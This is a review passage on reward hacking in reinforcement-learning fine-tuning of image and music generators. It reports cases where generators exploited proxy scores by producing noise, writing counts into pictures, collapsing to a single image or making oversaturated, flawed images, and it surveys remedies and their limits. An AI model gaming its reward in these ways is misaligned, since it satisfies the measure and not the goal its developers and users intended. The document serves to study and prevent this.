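By 2023, researchers had noticed that image generators could earn high rewards without producing the images the rewards were meant to encourage. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a generator rewarded for images that are hard to compress eventually produced only noise, as one would expect when the reward measures only complexity. Another, rewarded for showing the right number of animals, wrote the number in the picture instead. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) reports that generators often collapse to a single high-scoring image, and that randomly switching off 95% of the aesthetic classifier did not prevent this. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) attributes this failure to the fact that the average over all the random versions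 of the classifier is still a fixed score the generator can exploit.

More recent experiments have found the same pattern with newer generators and scores. *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) adjusted a generator's input to raise an aesthetic score for pictures of animals. Without a safeguard, that score rose while the scores from ImageReward and HPSv2, which it did not optimise, steadily fell. Those two scores are also proxies, so their fall is weaker evidence than people's judgements would be.

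*The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that training the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore raised its average score from 21.70 to 22.82, but that expert evaluators rated the quality of its pictures below that of the version without this training.

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator, Janus-Pro, using HPS, the family of preference scores that includes HPSv3, as the reward. The pictures became vivid and oversaturated, with duplicated limbs and distorted tennis rackets. To test whether existing scores would discourage such errors, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images, each with one sound image and one visibly flawed one. The flawed image had the higher LAION aesthetic score in 118 pairs and the higher HPS score in 94.

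Hong and colleagues then had GPT-4o rate the larger version of Janus-Pro before and after training. The last row of the table adds ArtifactReward, a second reward they designed to penalise visible errors.

| Training reward | Fit with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Training on HPS made the pictures less realistic but raised GPT-4o's rating of their aesthetics. This is over-optimisation if the engineer wanted believable photographs, but a vivid picture with a bent racket might still be beautiful. GPT-4o's rating is only another proxy for beauty. The loss of realism isn't inevitable, since the same training made pictures from the smaller version of Janus-Pro more realistic.

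A generator can also lose variety even when each picture is good. If one sunset deserves a high score, a thousand nearly identical sunsets deserve it too, because each picture is scored on its own. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) therefore measures loss of variety separately from over-optimisation. In *SMART* (2025), a music generator was trained on an automatic aesthetic rating for five times as long as usual, without the penalty for leaving its original behaviour, and its ratings rose but its pieces became more alike. Variety also depends on the training method. In *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025), a method called LOOP earned higher aesthetic rewards than the standard one, PPO, and kept more variety.

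### Remedies and their limits

The usual remedy is to increase β, but this also holds back improvement. When Mao et al. added such a penalty, PickScore reached only 21.84, hardly more than before training. He et al. apply the penalty only to the roughly 10% of pictures whose scores look least trustworthy. They trust a score less the further the picture's ranking on the reward exceeds its average ranking on two other scores. If a picture beats 95% of the others on the reward but only 40% and 50% on the other two scores, the gap is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50, and the penalty probably applies.

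He and colleagues tested this on a generator rewarded for spelling words correctly in pictures. Ordinary training raised its accuracy from 0.58 to 0.93 but lowered its HPSv3 score from 9.70 to 8.11. With the selective penalty, accuracy reached 0.92 and the HPSv3 score was 9.75. HPSv3 was not one of the two scores used to find suspicious pictures, so this result is reasonable evidence that the method helps. With a beauty reward, however, the penalty would miss any mistake that all the scores share. A picture of a glamorous face might beat 95% of pictures on the reward and nearly as many on the other scores, so the penalty wouldn't apply.

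Another approach is to add a reward that discourages the fault. ArtifactReward needed only about 200 example images, and it gave the image without the fault a higher score in 161 of Hong and colleagues' 202 pairs. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines a preference model trained on about 5 million votes with rewards for following the prompt and a penalty for kinds of reward hacking that its developers had observed. But somebody has to notice a fault before adding a penalty for it, as with subtracting attractiveness from a score.

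Mao and colleagues instead update the reward model during training. They score the generator's pictures against a set of good reference pictures, and if the generated ones start to score higher on average, they retrain the reward model to prefer the references. PickScore still reached 22.78, and evaluators preferred the quality of the results to that of ordinary training 70% of the time. The references came from another generator, Qwen-Image, so the method partly rewarded resemblance to that generator's pictures. In the illustrative design, people could regularly rate the generator's highest-scoring pictures for pleasure and beauty, and the engineer could add new contrast pairs from them. This would correct scoring errors as the generator began to exploit them, but it would need a steady supply of raters.

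Other remedies deal with narrower problems. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) replaces a picture's score with the lowest score among slightly altered versions of it. This should catch scores that depend on a few odd pixels, but not a general bias towards bright colours, which would survive small changes. To protect variety, *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to each picture's reward that depends on the other pictures the generator makes. This increased variety by up to 29% at the same reward, although the tests were on arranging objects and spelling words, not on an aesthetic score.

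*DeRaDiff* (2026) describes a way to adjust the strength of the training afterwards, while the generator is making a picture. This method can undo much of the shift in contrast and colour that over-optimisation causes. The paper's test measures how closely the pictures resemble those of a more lightly trained generator, not whether people find them more beautiful. But such a setting could give users the control that Guo and colleagues want, by letting anyone who finds the pictures too glossy turn the effect down.

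None of these methods accounts for how the generator's output may change people's taste. Guo and colleagues describe a loop in which polished pictures fill people's feeds, people come to see that look as normal, and their choices then train the next reward model. They present this as a risk and haven't measured it. If it happened, the score would match new ratings more and more closely, and the engineer might wrongly conclude that the score had become a better measure of beauty. Asking people who have seen few generated pictures to rate some of the same items would help show whether taste had shifted instead.
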